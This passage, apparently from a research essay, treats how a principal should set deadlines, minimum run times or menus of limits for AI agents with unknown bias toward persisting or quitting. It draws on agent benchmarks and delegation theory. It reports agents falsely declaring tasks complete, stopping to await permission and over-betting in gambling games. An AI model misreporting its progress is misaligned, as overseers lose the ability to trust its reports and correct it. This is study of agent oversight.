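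A fishing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring a continuation bias. The player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible. In each round it can add crab, octopus or fish, in quantities that change gradually and sometimes abruptly. A net holds only one kind, and switching to another empties it, but switching is still often the best choice. The researchers calculated the advantage of switching over staying at each point. They then found each player's indifference point, the advantage at which it was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player's indifference point is zero, and a positive value means that the player persists too long. Each model played 40 times.

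| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in each of 10 games and never in its other 30. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched too soon, although it also often failed to give a valid answer. Persisting reduced GPT-5's score only modestly, as it filled two fewer nets than people did. Qwen3 32B persisted less than GPT-5 but filled fewer nets, partly because it more often switched to the wrong animal.

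This experiment shows that several models persist too long in one setting, but not why. An agent might persist because it expects poor offers to recover or because it dislikes emptying a half-full net, and its behavior would look the same either way. It might also just be repeating its earlier choices. When GPT-5.4 did the paper's main task through a web browser, it tended to choose the same goals and actions again whether or not they had worked.

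### Failing to notice, and noticing without stopping

An agent may work on an impossible task because it doesn't realise it's impossible. To test this, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that several models had solved and removed the tools that every successful run had used. This gave them 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that about 94 per cent of a sample were impossible. Before starting, each of nine models had to judge whether the task was feasible and reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

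GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5 per cent of the tasks, the lowest rate of any model, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9 per cent, the highest. The kind of task mattered as much as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead on 29 per cent of the impossible tasks from a function-calling benchmark, which range from single calls to complex chains, and on 99 per cent of those from a benchmark of multi-turn retail and airline tasks. *AgentAbstain* found a similar weakness. Each of its 17 models got both versions of a task right in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs.

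These two experiments test only whether an agent notices a reason not to act. They don't measure how long an agent would have continued before giving up, so we can't calculate an over-run from them.

Cheng and colleagues also report that dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly going ahead from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent. In the o4-mini study, however, adding a second copy of the model seemed to make matters worse. A planner has a separate job, while two peers have to agree, so how agents divide the decision may matter more than how many there are.

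An agent can also lose information it once had. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes agents that work on a computer's command line for so long that the system has to summarise their history to make room. The summary may leave out failed attempts, and the agent then proposes a failed solution again as if it were new. This is one way a long context could make an agent stop late, but the evidence comes from individual cases and doesn't show how often this happens.

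Agents can recognise that a source has stopped helping and still keep querying it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the study of agents with a failing source of information, separated what the agents thought of each result from what they did next. When the source failed, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. After five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to give an answer on at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284, because it often knew the answer from training.

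That forced answer provides a benchmark that most studies lack. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answering after five useless results succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7 per cent. Over-optimism doesn't explain the delay for all of them. At 595 decision points, Llama-3.1-8B estimated that it was more likely to succeed by answering immediately than by continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them. If the models' own reports can be trusted, the remaining explanation is a habit of taking the next step.

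The same habit did more harm when the agent had a better option. In one version, the prompt mentioned a slower backup search and suggested using it when the main one wasn't useful. The two Qwen3 models switched at the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17 per cent of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate was 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the main search worked.

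### Budgets, instructions and freedom

The basic prompt in that study omitted the budget of eight actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so an agent might reasonably have kept searching. When the prompt included both, the smaller models kept going until the deadline, so doubling the budget roughly doubled their calls without making them more successful.

Waiting for a deadline isn't a fault if extra calls carry no penalty. The researchers therefore deducted 0.05 per call, with a correct answer worth 1. After the fifth useless result, the smaller models could expect 0.15 to 0.17 from answering at once, and two more searches would take away 0.10 of that. They still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the penalty by answering almost every question, whatever the search results.

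Putting a stopping rule in the prompt helped only a little. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed an instruction to answer after five useless results, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of what they had found. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, gives larger and smaller models different exit instructions. The larger models are allowed to leave once further progress is unlikely, and the smaller ones only if they believe the task is finished and no more attempts are needed. If two agents given different instructions stop at different times, the wording may be the cause rather than the model.

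A reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a chain of thought before acting, changed stopping times much more. Qwen3-32B answered 11 per cent of failing-source questions from memory without reasoning and 97 per cent with it. But with reasoning on, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47 per cent of questions whose source would have recovered after two failures. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning made models better at declining impossible tasks. The search experiment suggests that reasoning instead makes some models readier to stop in general, which would also improve their scores on a test made up of impossible tasks.

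Of the agents tested in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, only Claude Sonnet 5 became somewhat more likely to stop as useless results accumulated without help from the prompt. It still used up its budget on 45 per cent of the questions where it got five useless results in a row.

Letting an agent choose the size of its next step can also keep it going. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six older models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30 per cent. Each dollar bet lost ten cents on average, so a player maximizing expected money would not play. The models started with $100 and could stop whenever they liked. When every bet was fixed at $10, between 0 and 3 per cent of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the range was 5 to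 72 per cent.

A follow-up with Llama-3.1-8B narrowed down the cause. When the model had to keep its first stake, it went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games. When it could choose a new stake each round, up to the same maximum, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85 per cent. Bankruptcy depends on the size of bets as well as on when the player stops, so these figures don't measure an over-run. Where the prompt states the odds, the model is unlikely to have sincerely overestimated them, but the experiment can't distinguish a taste for risk from faulty reasoning. Describing a gambling game in the prompt may also encourage a model to play.

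In a second game, where the models chose among losing investments, Lee and colleagues asked them to set their own profit target. This raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent. The models raised the target during play in nearly half of those games, compared with 11 to 17 per cent of games without the request. An instruction to maximise the reward had no such effect. A target that an agent sets and can revise is therefore a poor substitute for a cutoff.

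### Stopping too soon

In long practical tasks, many failed runs end because the agent stops early. *BABA-Bench* (2026) has agents pursue a patient's case through many steps. Of 1,053 runs that left required work undone, 744 (71 per cent) ended because the agent declared itself finished, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work.

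Models differed greatly in how often they reached the action limit. Every incomplete run by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54 per cent of its runs. A larger budget might help Inkling but would do little for Gemini.

*DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get published research software to run, recorded how each run ended. The table combines runs that reached a time limit with those that reached a step limit.

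| Model | Runs the agent ended | Of these, failed | Runs that hit a limit | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 5 | 26 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 42 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28 | 15 | 23 | 22 |
| Grok-4.20 | 32 | 28 | 19 | 17 |

More than half of the 181 failures came from agents that had chosen to stop. Fifteen other runs, seven of them by GPT-5.3-Codex, hit a limit but passed the check. Some of those agents may have kept working unnecessarily after the software already ran, although others may have succeeded just before the limit.

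An agent that leaves work unfinished may not have stopped too soon. If it has no ideas left, it may be right to stop, even if it is wrong to claim success. *BABA-Bench* attributes most incomplete runs to agents that didn't find the route to a solution. The agents in the benchmark also often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. Stopping after such a report reflects an error about the state of the work, and the report would also mislead a principal who read it.

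*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) measured progress at every step for ten models acting in simulated physical environments. Depending on the model, 65 to 88 per cent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. Correct reports came, on average, within one or two steps after the agent succeeded. Some agents never reported that they had finished.

Agents also stop early to wait for permission. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asks agents to write a complete software project from a description. GPT-5 left 84.5 per cent of the tasks unfinished without declaring them done, typically because it stopped to ask whether to proceed. Qwen3-Thinking instead declared 49 per cent of the tasks complete in fewer than 100 turns, while Claude Sonnet 4 declared none complete that early. The 100-turn threshold is a convention, not an estimate of how long the work should take.

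Research agents can also stop before doing the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, named a result that would refute it, and then stopped after about 65 seconds to wait for its next instruction, without running an experiment. This is a single case, but neither a deadline nor a larger budget would have helped. A user who was present could have fixed the problem by telling the agent to continue.

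Making an agent continue after it stops can show whether it stopped too early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) tested this on long software-security tasks. Agents accomplished more when their runs continued past the first stop, so that stop had often come too soon. The gains shrank as the runs went on, and for one model they were about half as large on a harder set of tasks. Once an agent began giving stop replies in quick succession, it gained nothing more before its next memory summary or the end of the run in 96.1 per cent of cases for a DeepSeek model and 99.6 per cent for MiMo. A burst of stop replies was therefore strong evidence that the agent had stopped making progress, and much better evidence than a single reply. The comparison leaves out the cost of the extra turns, so it doesn't show whether the gains would have been worth it to a principal.

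### Sign and size

GPT-5 persisted too long in the fishing game but stopped to ask for guidance when writing software. The two settings differ in many ways, including whether there was a user to ask, but the contrast rules out one fixed bias that a principal could measure once and apply to every task. A model can also err in both directions on the same kind of task, as Qwen3-32B did when the researchers switched its reasoning mode on and off.

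In the few models tested so far, past spending has little effect on a single model's one-off decisions. A record of failed work has a moderate effect on most of the models in Xiao and Yu's experiment and a very large one on Qwen3-Next. In the search experiment, the more common problem is that the agent's judgement of the evidence doesn't affect its decision to stop. A principal who knows only that her agent judges results well therefore can't infer that it will stop at the right time.

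The size of the over-run is harder to establish because a budget can end the run before the agent stops on its own. If an agent should have answered after five actions but is still searching when its budget of eight runs out, it has over-run by at least three actions. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped at nine or at nine hundred. A longer budget only delays the cutoff. To measure the full over-run, an experiment would have to let some runs continue well past any sensible cutoff.

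None of these experiments gives a value for β. Calculating one would require giving the agent an open-ended task with a known chance of being solvable, a known rate of success if it is, and a real or at least believable cost for each step. The slot machine has stated odds, but the agent can't learn anything from failure. The search tasks have known answers, but the agent isn't told how likely the source is to recover. The experiments also don't show how much longer an agent would continue if told to keep going, or whether results from tasks with a few dozen steps apply to projects that run for days.

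## Choosing one deadline for an agent of unknown bias

A principal without a measured value of β may still have a rough idea of the risk, for instance that one agent in ten will run far too long. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, gave an early analysis of this situation. His principal knows only a probability distribution over the agent's tastes, and she controls the agent by limiting it to a range of decisions. Armstrong proves that she should never give a less reliable agent a wider range than a more reliable one, where "less reliable" means more likely, whatever the circumstances, to stray a given distance from her ideal.

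Guo's simplest illustration is a speed limit. A government can't tell careful drivers from reckless ones, so it stops everyone from driving fast, including careful drivers on an empty road. How low the limit should be depends on how many drivers are reckless. A deadline for AI agents involves the same trade-off, which Guo's payoffs let us express in hours.

### The condition for the best deadline

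Guo takes β as known, so the derivation here extends her model. Suppose that the principal sets one deadline T for every agent, and that an agent may stop earlier if it likes. What a slightly later deadline is worth to her follows from the earlier formula for a project that stops at T without a success. Extending the deadline by a short interval dt has no effect on agents that would already have stopped. For an agent with prior θ that would still be running, it changes her payoff by

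e^(−rT) · [θη(λ + r)e^(−λT) − (1 − θ)r] dt.

The first term in the brackets is the gain if the project is good, which shrinks as the silence lengthens. The second is the cost if it is bad. The principal has to add this up over all the agents still running, whatever mixture of priors and biases they have. Because the expression is linear in θ, the total depends only on how many agents there are and on their average prior, m. At the best deadline the total is zero, so

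T = (1/λ) ln[ m/(1 − m) · (λ + r)η/r ].

This is the principal's ideal stopping time for a project with prior m. The best single deadline is therefore her ideal stopping time for the average prior among the agents that would still be running at that deadline. This average uses the agents' starting priors, because the formula already accounts for the silence.

The deadline appears on both sides of the condition because it determines which agents are still running. In practice, she would try a value of T, work out which agents would still be running, and lengthen the deadline if their average prior justifies more time. If β is known, the agents still running are those with priors above θ*, and the condition reduces to Guo's definition of θ*.

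### What it means that an agent wants to continue

This example uses the same numbers as before (λ = 1, r = 0.1 and η = 1 for the principal), and the agent's prior is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. The principal would stop the poorer project after 1.30 hours and the better one after 3.50. The agent has either no bias or a bias of β = 20, which would make it run either project three hours longer than the principal would. The bias is equally likely on both projects.

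An unbiased agent with the poorer project stops at 1.30 hours. If the principal were sure that the agent was unbiased, she would know that any agent still working after that had the better project, and she could let it run for 3.50 hours. If the agent has the strong bias with probability q, an agent with the poorer project continues past 1.30 hours with probability q. An agent with the better project always continues, so seeing an agent still at work multiplies the odds that its project is the better one by 1/q. The odds rise by a factor of 10 when q is 0.1, but only 2 when q is 0.5. When the bias is certain, the principal learns nothing from the agent's wish to continue.

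The odds at the average prior m are (3 + q)/(1 + 3q), and the formula then gives the deadline. The last two columns of the table compare the principal's average payoff with what she would get if she knew every prior and could stop every project at her ideal time.

| Chance of strong bias | Average prior of agents still running | Best deadline (hours) | Value lost with no deadline | Value lost with best deadline |
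|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 3.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 3.27 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.73 | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 18.8% | 5.8% |

A ten per cent chance of a very strong bias shortens the deadline by only 14 minutes, because most agents that reach it still have good projects. In the first row, a later deadline would work equally well, because no agent would use the extra time.

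However biased the principal expects the agent to be, her best deadline never falls below 2.40 hours, the time she would choose for a project with the average prior of 1/2. As long as bias is unrelated to promise, agents with better projects are at least as likely to be still running, so the average prior of the projects still running can't be below the overall average. Armstrong proves more generally that the best range of decisions to allow an agent always includes the one the principal would make if she didn't delegate.

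When the bias is unknown, an agent that keeps going can lower the principal's estimate of its prior as well as raise it, whereas with a known bias it can only raise the estimate. Suppose q is 0.1 and there is no deadline. At three hours, the agents still running have an average prior of 0.70. At four hours, every unbiased agent has stopped, so only strongly biased agents remain and the average prior is back to 1/2. Because the average can fall as well as rise, the condition may have several solutions in other examples, and the principal then has to compare her payoffs at each.

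The same selection affects estimates of the bias from deployed agents. A principal who looks only at the runs that hit her deadline will overestimate how common strong bias is. If one agent in ten is strongly biased, strongly biased agents make up 18 per cent of those still running at the deadline, and if half are, they make up two-thirds.

### Why the average bias is the wrong number

Applying the known-bias rule to the average of the possible values of β can set the deadline too late or too early in this example. If q is 0.1, the average β is 2.9. Every agent with that bias and the poorer project would stop by 2.36 hours, so a deadline of 3.50 hours would look harmless, but one in ten agents with the poorer project would actually work until the deadline. If q is 0.5, the average β is 10.5, and every agent with that bias and the poorer project would run past 3.50 hours. The known-bias rule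 then gives a deadline of 2.40 hours, which is too tight because half of the agents with the poorer project would have stopped on their own at 1.30 hours.

Once an agent's bias is strong enough that it always works until the deadline, any further increase in bias makes no difference. Replacing β = 20 with β = 200 would greatly raise the average β but leave every deadline in the table unchanged. Knowing how often the agent ignores a poor outlook is therefore more useful for setting the deadline than knowing how long it would keep ignoring it.

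The results are more regular for more moderate biases. In the earlier example with priors spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, an agent known to have β = 2 gets a deadline of 3.50 hours. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average bias is still 2, but the condition gives 3.33 hours, so the uncertainty shortens the deadline by ten minutes.

The one-decision model explains this tightening. In *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, Tanner (2018) studies an agent whose shift k is unknown to the principal and independent of the state, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. He proves that when the principal's loss is the squared distance from her ideal action, a single common cap is best for any distribution of shifts, so she gains nothing by offering a menu of limits.

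The best cap follows from his set-up in a few lines. Under a cap c, an agent with shift k takes its favourite action in states below c − k, where the principal loses k² each time. In higher states s it takes c, and she loses (c − s)². Her average loss is

(c − k)k² + k³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

If she raises the cap slightly, the agent gets its favourite action in a few more states, at a cost of k² each. In return she avoids the same number of the worst shortfalls, which occur when the state is close to 1 and cost (1 − c)² each. When k is unknown, she balances the shortfall against the average of k², which gives

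c = 1 − √E[k²].

The formula holds as long as no possible shift is larger than the cap. An agent with a larger shift would choose the cap in every state, so any further bias would have no effect, as with β = 200.

If the shift is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the average of k² is 0.085 and the best cap is 0.708. Treating the average shift of 0.25 as certain would give a cap of 0.75. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance (0.0625 + 0.0225), so any spread lowers the cap even if the average shift stays the same. Each small increase in the cap does 16 times as much harm with the larger shift as with the smaller one, though the larger shift is only four times the size.

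The size of this effect depends on how quickly the loss grows with distance. If the loss were proportional to the distance, the same calculation would give a common cap of 0.75, and the spread would make no difference. If it were proportional to the cube of the distance, the cap would be 0.681. Tanner finds that screening becomes worthwhile when the loss rises more slowly than the square of the distance, so in that range the principal can do better than a single cap.

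In the quadratic example, ignoring the spread leads to a cap of 0.75, which raises the principal's average loss by only 1 per cent. Assuming that every agent has the larger shift leads to a cap of 0.6 and raises the loss by 8 per cent. Assuming that every agent has the smaller shift raises it by 18 per cent.

### What the principal has to assume

Both calculations assume that an agent's bias is unrelated to the promise of its project. Under that assumption, with half of all agents strongly biased, the best deadline was 2.73 hours. If the biased half are instead the agents with the poorer project, nobody stops at 1.30 hours, so the principal learns nothing from an agent's wish to continue, and the best deadline is 2.40 hours. If they are the agents with the better project, she can infer that everyone still working after 1.30 hours has a good prior, and the best deadline is 3.50 hours. A principal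 who knows only how common the bias is could therefore set a deadline far from the best one.

Which case applies depends on why the agent continues too long. Habit causes the longest over-runs on hopeless projects and moves the best deadline toward 2.40, while slow updating has its largest effect on promising projects.

The agent also has to behave the same with a deadline as without one. This is doubtful for language models, since the agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tended to work until close to the budget they were told about. If announcing a deadline makes unbiased agents use all of it, the principal in effect sets q to 1. She then loses the benefit of agents that would have dropped poor projects early, and should shorten the deadline to 2.40 hours. Enforcing a deadline without telling the agent might avoid this, but the agent then can't plan its work around the limit.

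She also needs a probability that the agent has the strong bias, though a rough one is enough in this example. If the true chance is 0.5 and she sets the deadline for 0.1, she loses 0.7 per cent of the full-information value. If the true chance is 0.1 and she sets it for 0.5, she loses 0.5 per cent. When the chance is 0.5, having no deadline instead of the best one loses her 5.8 per cent of that value, so having a deadline matters much more than getting it exactly right. The percentages could be larger for a project that is only just worth starting, because its total value is smaller. A principal who can't give even a rough probability would need a limit that works for any bias up to some bound.

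Armstrong also mentions that the agent might share the principal's goals but make random errors. The same result applies, so the larger the errors are likely to be, the less freedom the agent should get. He also suggests averaging the recommendations of several agents, which would reduce the risk from any one agent's tastes if the agents' tastes vary around the principal's. Copies of one language model probably share much of their bias, and averaging wouldn't remove the part they share.

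### Agents that stop too soon

With β = 1/20, an agent in the example never starts the poorer project and drops the better one after 30 minutes, long before any of the deadlines above. The principal loses 60 per cent of the value she could have had, about three times what she loses with an agent that has β = 20 and no deadline. Since early stopping is common in long practical tasks, it may be a larger problem than late stopping for many current agents.

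Armstrong's remedy for this error is a minimum working time. The principal should set only a maximum if her only worry is that the agent will work too long, and only a minimum if her only worry is that it will stop too early. If she fears both, she can work out each limit separately. The best minimum is her ideal stopping time for the average prior among the agents that would otherwise have stopped before it, which is the same logic that sets the best deadline.

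If half of the agents have β = 1/20 and the other half have no bias, the best minimum is 2.06 hours. It makes unbiased agents spend 46 minutes too long on poor projects, but cuts the overall loss from 30 to 4 per cent of the value.

These figures assume that the agent works as well in the extra time as it would if it had continued on its own. A user can stop a language model from ending its run, but the model may fill the time by repeating itself or checking finished work. A minimum run time is therefore less dependable than a deadline, which works whatever the agent does.

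### Whether to delegate at all

So far the principal has been choosing limits for an agent she has already decided to use. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when she should use one at all. Their principal is uncertain about the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it.

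They first consider a principal who would hand over any decision. If she and the agent have the same values, this requires what they call total trust, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect that too. If the agent's values may differ from hers, they prove, under some technical assumptions, that she would have to adopt its ranking of the options once she learned its beliefs and values. An agent with any bias toward continuing fails this test, because it would start some projects that she would not.

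Delegating a particular kind of task is much less demanding, because an agent's better information can outweigh its bias. Herrmann and colleagues analyse this with gambles that the agent can accept or decline. When both parties would face the same gambles, the principal works out each party's expected loss from accepting bad gambles and declining good ones, and delegates if the agent's is lower. This is equivalent to comparing expected payoffs.

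When the agent's reach gives it different gambles, they also subtract the gains from correct acceptances. The resulting score counts a missed opportunity twice, once as a loss and once as a missing gain. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, or leave the choice to Bob, who can rule out one of the values but has distorted payoffs. They report scores of −2.0 for Alice and −0.92 for Bob, where lower is better. Her expected payoff is 2.00 if she decides and 1.92 if he does, so the advice not to delegate is right, but the gap in payoffs is much smaller than the gap in scores.

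Another example is wrong to recommend that Alice pay Bob a fixed $50 to decide for her whether to open the box. The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Bob decides after ruling out one of these values. Opening the box is worthwhile for Alice only if he has ruled out −400, so his information is worth at most $29 to her, even if he uses it exactly as she would. The example would work with a fee of $10. These errors don't affect the theorem about handing over every decision, but a principal applying the framework would do better to compare expected payoffs directly.

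Herrmann and colleagues leave sequential decisions, such as when to stop a project, to future work, but the deadline example shows how delegating compares with doing the work oneself in one such case. Suppose the principal could do the work just as well as the agent, but would know only that the prior is 1/2 on average. She would stop at 2.40 hours and get 94 per cent of the full-information value. If she can enforce a deadline and the agent's only possible fault is a bias toward continuing, delegating is never worse than doing the work herself, even when the strong bias is certain. Without a deadline, she should delegate only if the chance of the strong bias is below 31 per cent.

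She can tolerate less risk of early stopping. If she can't enforce a minimum, a 10 per cent chance that the agent has β = 1/20 is enough to make it better for her to do the work herself.

The answer changes if the principal couldn't do the work at all. The agent that stops early would still bring her 40 per cent of the project's full-information value, and the agent with β = 20 would bring her 81 per cent even without a deadline. Both are better than leaving the project undone, so she may reasonably delegate work beyond her abilities to an agent she wouldn't trust with work she could do herself.

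## Letting the agent choose among limits

A single deadline applies equally to careful and stubborn agents. The principal could instead offer several sets of limits and let the agent pick one, hoping that agents with different biases will pick differently. Tanner's example is American regulation that let the regional Bell telephone companies choose between price caps and plans for sharing their earnings. If a menu separated AI agents, the principal would learn an agent's bias from its choice, without measuring it. But this can fail, as it does in Tanner's model under quadratic loss, where agents with different biases get the same cap.

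### Choosing before seeing the project

The state is still uniform between 0 and 1, and the shift k is still constant. The agent knows its own shift from the start, while the principal knows only how likely each shift is. She offers a menu of delegation sets and the agent picks one. The agent learns the state only after picking, and then chooses an action from that set.

In Guo's model, the agent already knows its prior when it chooses, so a biased pessimist can choose just as an unbiased optimist would, whatever the menu. Tanner's agent knows nothing about the state when it picks a set, so its choice can depend only on its bias. To copy this with an AI agent, a principal would have to ask for the choice before showing the agent the task.

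### Why plain caps don't separate the agents

Suppose the shift k is either 0.1 or 0.4. If the principal knew which, she would set a cap of 1 − k, which is 0.9 for the less biased agent and 0.6 for the more biased one. But if she lets the agent choose between the two caps, either type will choose 0.9, because it allows everything that 0.6 allows.

Two intervals can separate the agents if neither interval contains the other. In one of Tanner's examples, the principal offers [0.3, 0.5] and [0.8, 0.9], and losses are quadratic. The less biased agent picks the lower interval, since 0.8 is far too high for it in most states, and the more biased agent picks the higher one. But the principal wanted to hold the more biased agent to 0.6, and it never goes below 0.8. If the two shifts are equally likely, her average loss is 0.120. She would lose only 0.083 if she ignored the agent's information and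 fixed the action at 1/2.

In any menu of intervals that separates agents by bias, the more biased agents choose the higher caps because they care more about high actions. The principal would rather give the more biased agents the lower caps. She can therefore always find a single cap for all agents that is better for her, raising the caps that were too low for the less biased agents and lowering those that were too high for the others.

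### What a gap does

To keep the more biased agent from choosing the set with the high cap, the principal has to make that set less attractive, which she can do by removing some actions from the middle. For example, she could offer the set [0.1, 0.75] but forbid everything between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with a shift of 0.1 can still take the low actions, which it wants in 30 per cent of states. An agent with a shift of 0.4 never wants an action below 0.4, and the gap removes actions that it does want. It will accept a slightly lower cap to get a set without the gap.

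The principal can therefore offer the more biased agent a plain interval that starts at 0.4 and ends just below 0.75. The less biased agent won't choose this interval because it contains no low actions. Oddly, the less biased agent gets the more extreme options.

The gap makes the less biased agent's behaviour more variable. Without it, that agent's action is always 0.1 above the principal's ideal, unless the cap binds. When the agent wants an action inside the gap, it takes the nearer edge instead, so the excess is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and the average is still 0.1. If the principal's loss is proportional to the distance from her ideal, she is no worse off. If her loss is the square of that distance, she is worse off, because the larger excesses add more to her loss than the smaller ones remove.

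### When a menu is worth offering

Tanner's theorem assumes that each party's loss is the distance between the action taken and that party's ideal action, raised to a power ℓ that is at least 1 and the same for both parties. If ℓ is 2 or more, the best menu is one cap for all agents, whatever the possible shifts and their probabilities. If ℓ is below 2 and every shift is below 1/2, the best menu offers different sets to different agents, and some of the sets have gaps.

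The dividing line is at 2 because of how the costs of a small gap shrink. A gap that extends a distance Φ on either side of its centre costs an agent that wants the missing actions

2Φ^(ℓ+1)/(ℓ + 1).

This is what deters the more biased agent. For small Φ, the same gap costs the principal about

ℓ(ℓ − 1)k^(ℓ−2)Φ³/3

when an agent with shift k faces it. With ℓ = 1.5, halving the gap cuts her cost to an eighth but the deterrent only to about a sixth. A small enough gap therefore deters the more biased agent at almost no cost to her. With ℓ = 2, both expressions equal 2Φ³/3, and shrinking the gap no longer helps.

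For ℓ of 2 or more, Tanner's proof takes any set with gaps, fills the gaps, and then lowers the top of the set until the agent it was designed for is exactly as well off as before. The principal gains at least as much as that agent from the filling and loses less from the lowering, so she is better off overall. More biased agents find the new set no more tempting than the old one. Repeating this for every set leaves a collection of intervals, and the principal does better with one cap for all agents than with that collection.

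With quadratic loss and shifts of 0.1 and 0.4, the best common cap was 0.708. Creating a gap in the less biased agent's set by removing the actions between 0.4 and 0.6 would let the principal lower the other agent's cap by only 0.0014. This would reduce her loss by about 0.0001 when she faces the more biased agent and increase it by 0.0007 when she faces the less biased one.

The theorem assumes a uniform state and a shift unrelated to it. The proof for ℓ below 2 also needs every agent to have some bias, although the model allows a shift of zero. The principal shares an unbiased agent's ideal, so a gap harms her exactly as much as it harms that agent. With absolute loss and equally likely shifts of 0 and 0.4, a small gap does her three times as much harm as good. This matters for AI agents because a principal who is unsure about the bias will often think there may be none.

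Tanner also leaves open whether random limits would do better. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) suggests they might help with screening, since its principal uses differences in variance to separate agents' reports. But that principal knows the bias and is trying to learn the state. The random rule in *Delegation without Priors*, which protects the principal against the worst case, also includes gaps.

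### How much the menu gains

Tanner illustrates the case for screening with absolute loss and equally likely shifts of 0.1 and 0.4. His paper gives 0.7 as the best common cap, but this appears to be a slip. It lists 0.8 as the ideal cap for the less biased agent, where his own formula, 1 − k, gives 0.9. Under a common cap c, the principal's average loss from an agent with shift k is

ck − k²/2 + (1 − c)²/2.

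Averaging over the two shifts and setting the derivative to zero gives c = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Her average loss is then 0.17625. The menu in the paper, with caps of 0.70 and 0.69, gives an average loss of 0.17703, which is better than a common cap of 0.7 but worse than the best common cap, 0.75.

The idea still works with the correct cap. Suppose the gapped set is [0.1, 0.4] together with [0.6, 0.75], and the plain set is [0.4, 0.74]. The table shows what each agent and the principal would lose on average under each set.

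| Agent's shift | Agent's loss, gapped set | Agent's loss, plain set | Principal's loss, gapped set | Principal's loss, plain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0713 | 0.1098 | 0.1013 | 0.1478 |
| 0.4 | 0.2213 | 0.2178 | 0.2513 | 0.2498 |

As intended, the less biased agent prefers the gapped set and the more biased agent prefers the plain one. The principal's average loss falls by about 0.0007, or 0.4 per cent, to 0.17553. A more elaborate menu lets the less biased agent choose anything from 0.1 to 0.35, but only 0.55 or 0.75 above that. The principal can then lower the more biased agent's cap to 0.725, and her gain rises to about 1 per cent.

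These gains are comparatively small. Setting the common cap at 0.70 instead of 0.75 raises her loss by 0.00125, which is more than the simple menu reduces it. If she knew the shift and could set caps of 0.9 and 0.6, her loss would fall by 0.01125, about 15 times the reduction from the menu. The menu does reveal the shift, but she has to promise in advance not to use this information fully, because otherwise the agents would choose differently.

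Mistakes in choosing a set also harm the principal. The more biased agent's losses from the two sets differ by less than 2 per cent, so it has to predict its own future wishes very accurately to choose correctly. If it picks the gapped set by mistake, the principal only forgoes her gain. But if the less biased agent picks the plain set, she loses 0.0466 more than under the common cap. When both agents err equally often, an error rate of 3 per cent is enough to make the menu worse than the common cap. The principal could raise the tolerable error rate to 14 per cent by extending the plain set down to 0.22. But the less biased agent would then barely prefer its own set and would be more likely to choose wrongly.

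### Gaps in a project's running time

For a project, a gap would be a rule such as "stop within the first hour, or carry on for at least three". The loss from a badly timed stop isn't proportional to a single power of the error. In the earlier example with a prior of 1/2, doubling an over-run from 42 to 84 minutes slightly more than triples the loss, from 2.0 to 6.4 per cent of the project's value. Under squared loss it would quadruple, and under absolute loss it would double. Stopping 84 minutes too soon loses 19.6 per cent, more than five times as much as stopping 42 minutes too soon. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether a menu of running times would help.

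Letting the agent choose among limits can fail, as the example with one deadline for all agents shows. In that example, the prior is 1/4 or 3/4, and half of the agents are unbiased while the others have β = 20. Suppose the principal allows any stop up to 1.30 hours, or a run of exactly 3.50 hours. This is perfect for the unbiased agents, who want to stop at 1.30 or 3.50 hours. But the strongly biased agents want to run for about 4.3 hours on the poorer project and 6.5 on the better one. A gap in the allowed times deters an agent only if it covers times at which that agent would want to stop, so these agents take 3.50 hours in both cases and prefer this set to any plain deadline shorter than that.

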